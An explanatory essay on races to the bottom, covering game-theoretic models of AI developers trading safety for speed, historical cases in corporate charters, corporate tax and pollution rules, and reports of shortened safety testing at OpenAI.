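# Races to the bottom, and whether staying out of a contest cedes ground to rivals

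## What is a race to the bottom, and what can a competitor do about it?

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party lowers a standard to gain on the others, leaving all of them worse off than if all had kept it. The standard can be a safety test, a tax, a rule of company law or a limit on weapons. The development of advanced AI is a much-debated current case, and many of the people working on it would like it to go more slowly. A competitor unhappy with such a race can leave it. The usual objection is that leaving hands the contest to less careful rivals. The strength of that objection depends partly on what sort of game the competitors are in.

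Two AI developers, A and B, each choose between careful work, with thorough testing before release, and hasty work, which skips some testing and reaches the market sooner. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, all things considered, with A's number first.

| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
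| **A hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, so game theorists call rushing a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both rush and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

Both developers rushing is also an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone in it. If A switches to being careful while B keeps rushing, A drops from 2 to 1. Both developers being careful is not an equilibrium, because either could move from 3 to 4 by rushing.

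This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950. Flood and Dresher doubted that equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners who would each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios called the AI companies' position in July 2026 a classic prisoner's dilemma.

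### One number changes the game

Suppose a developer that rushes alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because it wins the market but takes the blame for the accidents. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, because care earns 3 rather than 2.5 against a careful rival and haste earns 2 rather than 1 against a hasty one. This game is called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both rush, and both developers prefer the first.

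Two developers who both want the careful outcome, and would both stick to it, can still end up rushing because neither is sure enough that the other will be careful. With these numbers, A does better by being careful only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. At even odds, being careful is worth 2 to A on average, and rushing is worth 2.25.

The contest becomes a game of chicken if the lone hasty payoff goes back to 4 and the payoff when both rush falls from 2 to 0, perhaps because two hasty developers cause a disaster that ruins the whole industry. Haste is again the best reply to care, but the best reply to haste is now care, which earns 1 instead of 0. In the stable outcomes, one developer rushes and the other gives way. Each therefore has a reason to look reckless, since a developer that convinces its rival it will rush no matter what gets 4. In another equilibrium,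 each picks at random with even odds, so the disaster happens one time in four.

| Game | Change from the first table | Best reply to a careful rival | Best reply to a hasty rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | hasty | hasty |
| Stag hunt | lone hasty gets 2.5 | careful | hasty |
| Chicken | both hasty get 0 | hasty | careful |
| Harmony | both changes at once | careful | careful |

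Calling a contest a race therefore doesn't settle what a competitor should do, or even whether the race is to the bottom. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a single round gives two hasty players 2 each and two careful players only 1 each. In that round, haste is the better choice whatever the other player does, and both players do better when both are hasty than when both are careful. Game theorists call this arrangement Deadlock. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as risk builds up. Two careful players can expect a total of 59, while two hasty players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so mutual haste is worse once the chance of ruin exceeds about 13 percent.

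The dispute over which game describes AI is mostly about a few quantities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Suppose a careful country has a 20 percent chance of finishing first against a hasty one, and first place is worth 10 units more than second. Rushing against a careful rival then raises a country's chance from 50 to 80 percent, a gain worth 3 units. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared danger from rushing does each of them less than 3 units of harm, and in a game with the structure of a stag hunt if it does more.

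*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when a country would want to build superhuman AI if its rival held off. That depends on how bad losing control of the AI would be compared with how good winning would be. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the two are equally large, it takes a 50 percent chance. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this calculation, because a country whose rival has stopped cannot lose. One reader replied that a leader who expects AI to cure ageing may value winning very highly, which would raise the chance of disaster needed to change the game.

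Both models assume that the danger is the same whether one side rushes or both do. Under that assumption, a country that holds back while its rival rushes does not reduce the danger, so rushing is always the best reply to a rival that rushes, and a game of chicken cannot arise. If a second hasty developer adds to the danger, as in the chicken table above, holding back may be the better reply to a reckless rival.

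The two sides need not be in the same position either. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one country a lead. In one of the cases they find, which they call "subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees its only chance to overtake. A table in which A and B have identical payoffs cannot produce that result for these reasons.

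### Brandeis and the race of laxity

The idea of a race to the bottom is older than the game theory. In 1931 Florida passed a law taxing chain stores more heavily than independent shops, and the chains sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax, six to three, in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). In his dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis (1933) reviewed the history of American company law to show why a state might reasonably fear large corporations.

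States had long capped the size of companies. New York's general limit on a business corporation's capital was $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. The leading industrial states then dropped such limits. According to Brandeis, their lawmakers still saw the dangers but had concluded that the limits were futile, since a company could get its charter from another state and keep doing business where it was. He described a race "not of diligence, but of laxity," in which smaller states had removed the safeguards from their own laws because they wanted the fees.

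New York removed its ceiling in 1890, after companies had begun to leave for New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. The legislature revised the law later that year and again in 1901. New Jersey kept its appeal through all this: in the first seven months of 1899 it chartered 1,336 companies with more than $2 billion of authorized capital between them. (Delaware later took over its role.)

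New York fits the role of developer A well, because it lowered a standard it would have preferred to keep. New Jersey fits the role of developer B less well, because it collected the revenue and had no obvious reason for regret. To call this a race to the bottom in the strict sense, we have to count the harm that giant corporations did everywhere, including in New Jersey.

### Four responses

A developer that dislikes the direction of a race can stay out of it, match its rival, compete while holding a higher standard, or try to agree with its rival on a shared limit.

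Abstaining means leaving the contest, or holding back in it, whatever the rival does. The tables above don't include leaving, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma that does. If either player opts out, both get a fixed payoff somewhere between the both-hasty and both-careful values, say 2.5. Opting out then beats rushing against a hasty rival, so mutual haste is no longer an equilibrium. But in that game, A's exit also ends the contest for B. The case against abstaining rests on the fact that real competitors keep going after a company quits AI, and the company still has to live in the world they build.

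Matching means basing one's own conduct on a rival's. A may match B's effort, restraint or safety standards, and the choice matters a great deal. A can keep pace with B's spending without copying B's shortcuts, whereas New York copied the shortcuts. A must also be able to see what B is doing and have time to respond, so matching works only in contests with more than one round.

A developer can hold a higher standard while competing at full effort. In the first table, doing the careful work earns it 1 whenever B rushes, which is the lowest payoff. People who choose this course usually count on customers, staff or regulators to reward the careful developer, which would force B to follow. The table doesn't include those rewards. If B does follow, the result is a race to the top, in which one competitor's higher standard leads others to raise theirs.

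A joint limit aims for the outcome worth 3 to each party, and how hard it is to keep depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by cheating, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, each wants to comply as long as the other does, so inspection may be enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) say they think a race to superhuman AI is a stag hunt. They suggest that one side could make a conditional commitment, which is a pledge to hold back as long as the other side does. They add that once a state believes its survival is at stake, no realistic pledge could hold it back while its rival races.

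In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. The signatories sought a collective arrangement because, according to Axios, they accept that no single company can feasibly slow down alone.

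### The ceding-ground argument

Ceding ground means losing influence over the outcome to rivals by abstaining. Roussel and colleagues quote a typical warning, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank: a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has defended its own place in the race with a version of the same reasoning. Set out in steps, it runs:

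1. Rivals will go on with the work whether or not the abstainer does.
2. Those rivals are less careful than the abstainer.
3. Influence over how the work turns out requires taking part in it.
4. Therefore abstaining makes the outcome worse.

New York's lawmakers could have argued that companies would get their charters somewhere, that New Jersey required less of them, and that the state that grants a charter has a say in how the company runs.

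Whether rivals will go on regardless depends on how a withdrawal affects them, and the most direct evidence is what competitors did after earlier withdrawals. This evidence gives a replacement rate, which is the share of the withdrawn effort that rivals make up. If A stops work that took 100 engineers and B hires 60 more in response, the rate is 60 percent. Evidence about rivals' intentions matters too, because a competitor's own participation may keep them going. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country which refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, since it no longer gives them a reason to fear being overtaken. This could happen in a stag hunt, where B may be rushing only because it expects A to, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where B rushes whatever A does.

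Assessing the claim about carefulness requires comparing how competitors behave, using test results, accident records, outside audits, and promises kept and broken. The comparison should consider how the abstainer would behave under the pressure of the race, which may make it less careful than it is today. It should be compared only with the rivals who would take up its customers and staff, and they need not be the most reckless ones in the field.

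The claim about influence can be usefully tested by comparing cases where outsiders such as regulators, standards bodies or campaigners changed how an industry worked with cases where an insider tried to and failed. A competitor can stay in the contest without having influence over it. New York, for example, kept some of its companies by loosening its law, but then had to apply the looser law to them.

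Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not be, because A's presence also adds to the race. Its work advances the technology, and its progress gives B a reason to hurry. The conclusion holds only if the influence A gains by staying outweighs the harm from adding to the race. If competition from A leads B to release a system six months early, A's influence has to do more good than six more months of testing would have.

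## Why do competitors cut safety when none of them wants the result?

A table with two choices, careful or hasty, can't show how far a standard will fall or what would make it fall further. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead presents a model in which each team picks its own level of safety. Much of the later work on AI races builds on this model or disputes it.

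Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome, because only the first AI counts.

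A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much it minds that win. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which always makes up for a difference in skill if µ is 0.1 but seldom does if µ is 10.

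### A race between two teams

In one example, two teams, A and B, have enmity 1 and µ at 1.5. Neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is no danger, so each can expect a payoff of 0.5. If A alone lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. At enmity 1, a safe win is worth 1 more than a loss, so this raises A's expected payoff by about 0.0067. But A now runs a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so A benefits from cutting safety, and B can make the same calculation.

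As both teams cut safety, a win becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. The gain from a further cut shrinks, while the loss stays at 0.005. At a safety level of 0.75, the gain is 0.75 × 0.0067, which is also 0.005, so neither team has a reason to cut further.

The chance of disaster is then 25 percent. Each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained an advantage, but each team's expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375. For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

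### More teams, more enmity, more information

The paper's formulas also cover races in which each team knows its own capability, and races in which each team knows everyone's. With µ still at 1.5, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
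| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Adding teams raises the risk here because each team is less likely to win. A cut in safety does harm only if the team that made it wins, and with five ignorant teams that happens one time in five. Cutting safety still raises a team's chance of winning by as much as before, so each team does best by cutting further, down to a safety level of 0.3.

Adding teams can lower the risk, however, if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

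Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version, because a team that can accept its rival's success has less to gain by beating it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rivalry between states, reports a related result. When the two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

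Less intuitively, teams generally choose less safety when they know their own capability. In the first row of the table, a team with this knowledge chooses a safety level of half its capability. A weak team knows that it will probably lose if it is careful, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses only 0.75, the level every team chose without this knowledge. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5.

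When everyone's capability is public, the stronger team always wins, and it chooses less safety the smaller its lead, so close races are the most dangerous. With enmity 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. Its rival could draw level only by dropping all precautions, and a win with no precautions is certain to end in disaster, so the rival doesn't try. If the leader were any safer, the rival could gain by overtaking it.

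Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut corners to win when they learn they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. The 2013 model is the extreme case, because the highest score wins however small the margin, so it may overstate the danger of a near tie. Still, any agreement that relies on inspection faces a problem, because inspectors who check a rival's precautions may also reveal how close the race is.

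### Splitting an industry among more firms

AI developers have limited chips and researchers, and whatever they use for speed they can't use for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this trade-off. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the same pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

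Firms in the model expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than a critical size. In larger markets, they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This reasoning is close to the ceding-ground argument, and firms that follow that argument can end up in a race that none of them would choose to start.

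Two of the policy results are surprising. In a market with few firms, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer because some of the extra resources go to safety, so limiting computing power in such a market could make AGI less safe. If one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

An earlier model by one of the same economists gives a different answer about numbers. In it, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained developer. Restraint costs nothing except competitive strength, and strength decides the winner through a Tullock contest, a standard formula for turning effort into a chance of winning. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a single developer is safest and that two rivals are the worst case. With more rivals, a little extra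 recklessness is less likely to change who wins. (This holds as long as the most reckless developer would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.)

A merger that takes an industry from three firms to two would therefore reduce the danger in the 2026 model and increase it in Polborn's. In Polborn's equilibrium, all developers show the same restraint, and how much depends only on the preferences of the most reckless one. The others would only weaken themselves by being more careful.

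### When does a safety rule help?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) models a race over many rounds to work out when a rule against unsafe work is needed. A team that ignores safety saves the cost of precautions and works faster, say 1.5 times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Over time, teams copy whichever strategies earn the most.

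In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe teams reach it 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn more per round on average unless the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. But an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, and that temptation makes unsafe work spread whenever the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent.

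| Chance of a setback | Teams would earn most if all were | Teams end up | A rule requiring safety is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | unsafe | unsafe | harmful |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe | helpful |
| Above 78% | safe | safe | unnecessary |

Only the middle row describes a race to the bottom. Its range widens as more teams join, because a larger field is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins. With five teams, the range is 33 to 94 percent.

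"Harmful" in the top row refers to welfare, which Han and colleagues measure by the average payoff of the teams in the race, counting earlier success as a benefit. If a setback also hurt people outside the race, a rule would be worth having at a risk below 33 percent.

In a long race, teams care more about steady income than about a distant prize, and they can end up being safer than is best for their own earnings. If precautions cost a quarter of what the market pays out each round and unsafe teams are never caught, teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do better than unsafe teams once the chance of a setback passes 25 percent. But until that chance reaches 50 percent, the teams would earn more if all were unsafe. Between 25 and 50 percent, Han and colleagues would therefore encourage risk-taking, again counting only the teams' own payoffs.

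### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

A developer may hurry because it wants its profits sooner, because others would bear much of the harm, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies each of these reasons for three AI labs. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

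Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce danger for a lab to accept it. He measures danger as accumulated hazard, where 1 percent is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Labs bound by a common rule would accept the month if it cut the hazard by 0.25 percent. A racing lab would require a cut of 8.3 percent, 33 times as much.

| Source of pressure | Percent a month | Where it comes from |
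|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Later profits are worth less, at 3 percent a year |
| Harm that falls on others | 0.50 | Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 | Arriving earlier takes the prize from rivals |

The last figure is what remains after the other two, so it depends heavily on the scenario. Gan took most of that scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to 40 percent. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and that the prize is half the industry's value at the end.

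At that pace, a month's delay would remove 8.3 percent of the hazard. Discounting and harm to others explain only 0.75 percentage points of that, so Gan made the contest strong enough to account for the rest. At this fitted strength, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which is not extreme. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the reduction the racing lab requires drops to 1.7 percent a month, and the contest accounts for slightly less than 1 percentage point of it.

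The three labs behave very differently without the contest:

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone achieves 91 percent of the common rule's reduction in the chance of catastrophe. But the contest's share of the danger depends on the order of removal. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then provides only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. In the milder scenario the average is 44 percent, so harm to others becomes the larger cause. The two pressures multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to everything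 it gains from speed, including the prize.

In Gan's model, safety work alone leaves a high chance of catastrophe. If every racing lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, it also puts more into capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort lowers it to 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the labs race as fast as before.

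One lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

Openness slows the race here, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Knowing a rival's strength can intensify a race, but sharing the findings themselves removes the lead that the labs are racing for. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and only in part, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

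### When safety helps a product sell

In all these models, the winner gets something the losers don't, and a developer must give up speed or strength to be safer. In most of them, each team also commits to a course at the start. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead change speed at any moment, and they sometimes pause together.

The trade-off weakens if customers will pay for safety. In the earlier example of two teams with enmity 1 and µ at 1.5, suppose the extra income from a safer product makes up half the ground a team loses by taking precautions. The chance of disaster then falls from 25 percent to zero when neither team knows any capability, from 50 to 15 percent when each knows only its own, and from 52 to 30 percent when both know both. If the extra income makes up all the lost ground, a team gains nothing by cutting safety and there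 is no race to the bottom.

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe teams may be found out in any round, and if they are, nobody uses their product that round. In the long race, with precautions again costing a quarter of the market, teams that always work safely outdo unsafe ones only when the chance of a setback is above 64 percent, if customers never find out. If customers find out half the time, the safe teams do better even with no chance of a setback. But in the short race, the chance of being found out doesn't change the thresholds, because the final prize still goes to whoever finishes first. Market pressure is therefore weakest when developers believe the decisive breakthrough is near.

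Making firms pay for accidents is another way to reward care. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now or test it first. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market but not all of it, pays for part of any harm, and can withdraw the product if it proves unsafe. When the product is fairly likely to be safe, the firms may release it too early. If the risk is higher, they may release it too late, because each waits for the other to try it out on the public. If the risk is higher still, neither releases it early, and competition does no damage.

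The right level of liability can align the two firms' joint interest with society's. But each firm can still gain by going first, so Choi and colleagues would also reduce that advantage or, where this isn't possible, regulate the release directly.

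## Do races to the bottom happen in practice?

A falling standard confirms the theory only if competition caused the fall and left the competitors worse off. Researchers have looked for evidence of both in company law, corporate tax and pollution control, where the records go back decades. The evidence on AI is more recent, and there is less of it.

### Delaware's companies

By January 1973, Delaware had chartered 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange. William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware had attracted them with laws that favoured managers at shareholders' expense. Delaware depended on the fees, and managers have a large say in where a company incorporates. Cary called the result a race to the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

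Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had the economics backwards, as Reincorporation Tracker's *Corporate Law History* puts it. If Delaware let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and a buyer could take them over cheaply and replace the managers. Managers therefore had good reason to choose the law investors preferred, and states competing for charters would race to the top.

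If Winter was right, Delaware companies should be worth more than similar companies elsewhere. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines 2001) found that they were, using Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. But *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian 2004) found the premium only among small firms, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger firms, which made up 98 percent of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (Francis 2015) reports evidence suggesting that a Delaware charter lowers a company's value.

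Nevada should be a sharper test because its corporate law is laxer than Delaware's. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar 2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada lowers share prices, and it cites a study in which Nevada firms had a higher Tobin's Q than Delaware firms. Companies that choose Nevada may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that lax law is good for shareholders.

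Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, reviews the debate and calls the evidence "almost necessarily inconclusive". Share prices rise by about 1 percent when a company announces a move to another state, which seems to favour Winter's race-to-the-top theory. But shareholders have to approve these moves, and the figure can't show how many good moves managers blocked. Moderate versions of the race-to-the-top and race-to-the-bottom theories are also hard to tell apart, because both accept that managers sometimes choose a law that protects them and lowers the company's value.

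Kahan also doubts there is much of a race. Most states would earn little from attracting charters, because they charge a low flat fee or tax companies on their in-state business, wherever they are chartered. He thinks only Delaware competes seriously, with Nevada perhaps serving a niche. Nevada raised its maximum annual charge from $85 to $11,100 in 2003 and attracts 6 to 7 percent of the companies that incorporate outside their home state.

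Firm-value studies measure only the law's effect on shareholders, but the old limits on company size that Brandeis described were meant to protect everyone else. A loss to workers or small competitors wouldn't show up in share prices. *Corporate Charter Competition* (2017) argues that competition among states can produce only deregulation, rather than a race to the top or the bottom, because no state can impose meaningful rules on companies that are free to leave. The disappearance of the size limits fits that account well.

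### Corporate tax

Corporate tax rates fell much more clearly. According to *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2019), the average rate worldwide dropped from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018, and competition between countries was a major reason. In a separate series with different coverage, from the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*, the average falls from 28.0 percent in 2000 to 21.5 percent in 2019 and then levels off, at 21.2 percent in both 2020 and 2026.

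Gidron, Wier and Zucman (2026) note in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that corporate tax revenue stayed fairly stable as a share of GDP while rates halved, partly because profits grew from 14 percent of world income in 1975 to 20 percent in 2023. The rate that companies actually paid fell from 27 percent in 1967 to 20 percent in 2023. A 27 percent tax on profits worth 14 percent of income raises 3.8 percent of income, and a 20 percent tax on profits worth 20 percent raises 4 percent. Governments therefore collect about the same share of income as before, but less than the old rates would have raised from the larger profits.

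Much of what countries compete for is profit that companies report there but earn elsewhere. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, while local companies reported about 50 cents. Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted 34 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2023, up from 4 percent in 1975, at a cost of about 8 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue.

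Tax havens benefit from this race. Tørsløv and colleagues found that by taxing huge paper profits at less than 5 percent, the havens raised more revenue relative to national income than the United States did. Their position is much like New Jersey's in the 1890s.

In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15 percent minimum tax for large multinationals, and the first of them began applying it in 2024. If a company pays 5 percent on its profits in a haven, another country where it operates, usually the one with its headquarters, can collect the remaining 10 percent. The company then saves little by using the haven, and the haven gives up tax revenue by keeping its rate low.

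Several havens now collect the top-up tax themselves. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead says fewer than 10 percent of its multinationals are leaving because of the increase. Ireland expects the tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

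The first year of the global minimum tax produced encouraging results. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, a 2026 OECD study, compares multinationals just above the tax's revenue threshold of €750 million with those just below it. Thomas reported for Reuters that companies above the threshold paid higher rates and that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion, with limited evidence of any effect on jobs or investment. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* calls the investment finding premature, and one year is a short time to observe changes in where companies build.

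The global minimum tax has only partly held. Since January 2026, American multinationals have been exempt from the two rules that let other countries charge them top-up tax on profits booked elsewhere. They still owe any top-up tax a country charges on profits booked there, according to EY (2026), an accounting firm. Even with this exemption, the OECD (2026) expects the minimum tax to reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 percent compared with having no minimum anywhere.

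The agreement can't fully explain why tax rates have steadied, because the average had already levelled off by 2020. Countries may also start to compete in other ways. Speck asks whether they will now attract multinationals with tax incentives instead. That would fit a prediction a legal scholar made about environmental law three decades earlier.

### Pollution and the California effect

Many American lawyers once justified national pollution standards by arguing that states would otherwise relax their own to attract factories. In a 1992 article, *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition*, Richard Revesz objected that a state which accepts a dirty factory gets the pollution along with the jobs. A government that weighs the two sensibly will stop relaxing its rules when the harm from extra pollution outweighs the benefit of extra jobs. Competition between states would then be no more harmful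 than competition between shops. Revesz accepted that pollution drifting into other states was a good reason for national rules, but considered it a separate problem.

He added that even if states were racing to the bottom, national pollution standards wouldn't stop them. States that could no longer offer lax pollution rules could offer low taxes or weak workplace safety rules instead.

His first objection depends on governments counting all the local harm, and they may not. In a 1990s survey by the legal scholar Kirsten Engel, many state officials acknowledged that fear of losing industry affected their environmental decisions. But the economists John List and Shelby Gerking found no general decline in environmental quality after the Reagan administration gave states more control in the 1980s.

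Polluting industry does move in response to regulation. Michael Greenstone found that American counties under strict federal air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987, relative to less regulated counties. Some of those jobs went to the less regulated counties, so the figure overstates the national loss. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that American industries whose pollution costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports.

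But a factory moving to a place with laxer rules doesn't mean that governments elsewhere lowered their standards to keep their own factories. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that air pollution from American manufacturing fell by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. Most of the fall came from making the same products more cleanly, largely because of tighter regulation, rather than from moving dirty production abroad.

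Strict standards can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt California's limits. Carmakers couldn't afford to abandon so large a market, and making one clean model for several states was often cheaper than making two. Companies that already met the stricter standard also had less reason to oppose it elsewhere. Congress eventually brought national limits closer to California's.

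The effect is strongest for rules about products. A carmaker that sells in California has to meet the state's exhaust limits wherever its factory is, but it can avoid California's limits on factory smoke by making its cars in another state. The government of the large market also needs the legal power to set its own rules. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions revoking federal permission for several of California's newer vehicle standards, and California sued.

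### Safety testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangers. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

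METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that month that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, so the complaints didn't come only from anonymous insiders. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, however.

OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that OpenAI and other companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. Some developers had published safety reports months after releasing their models.

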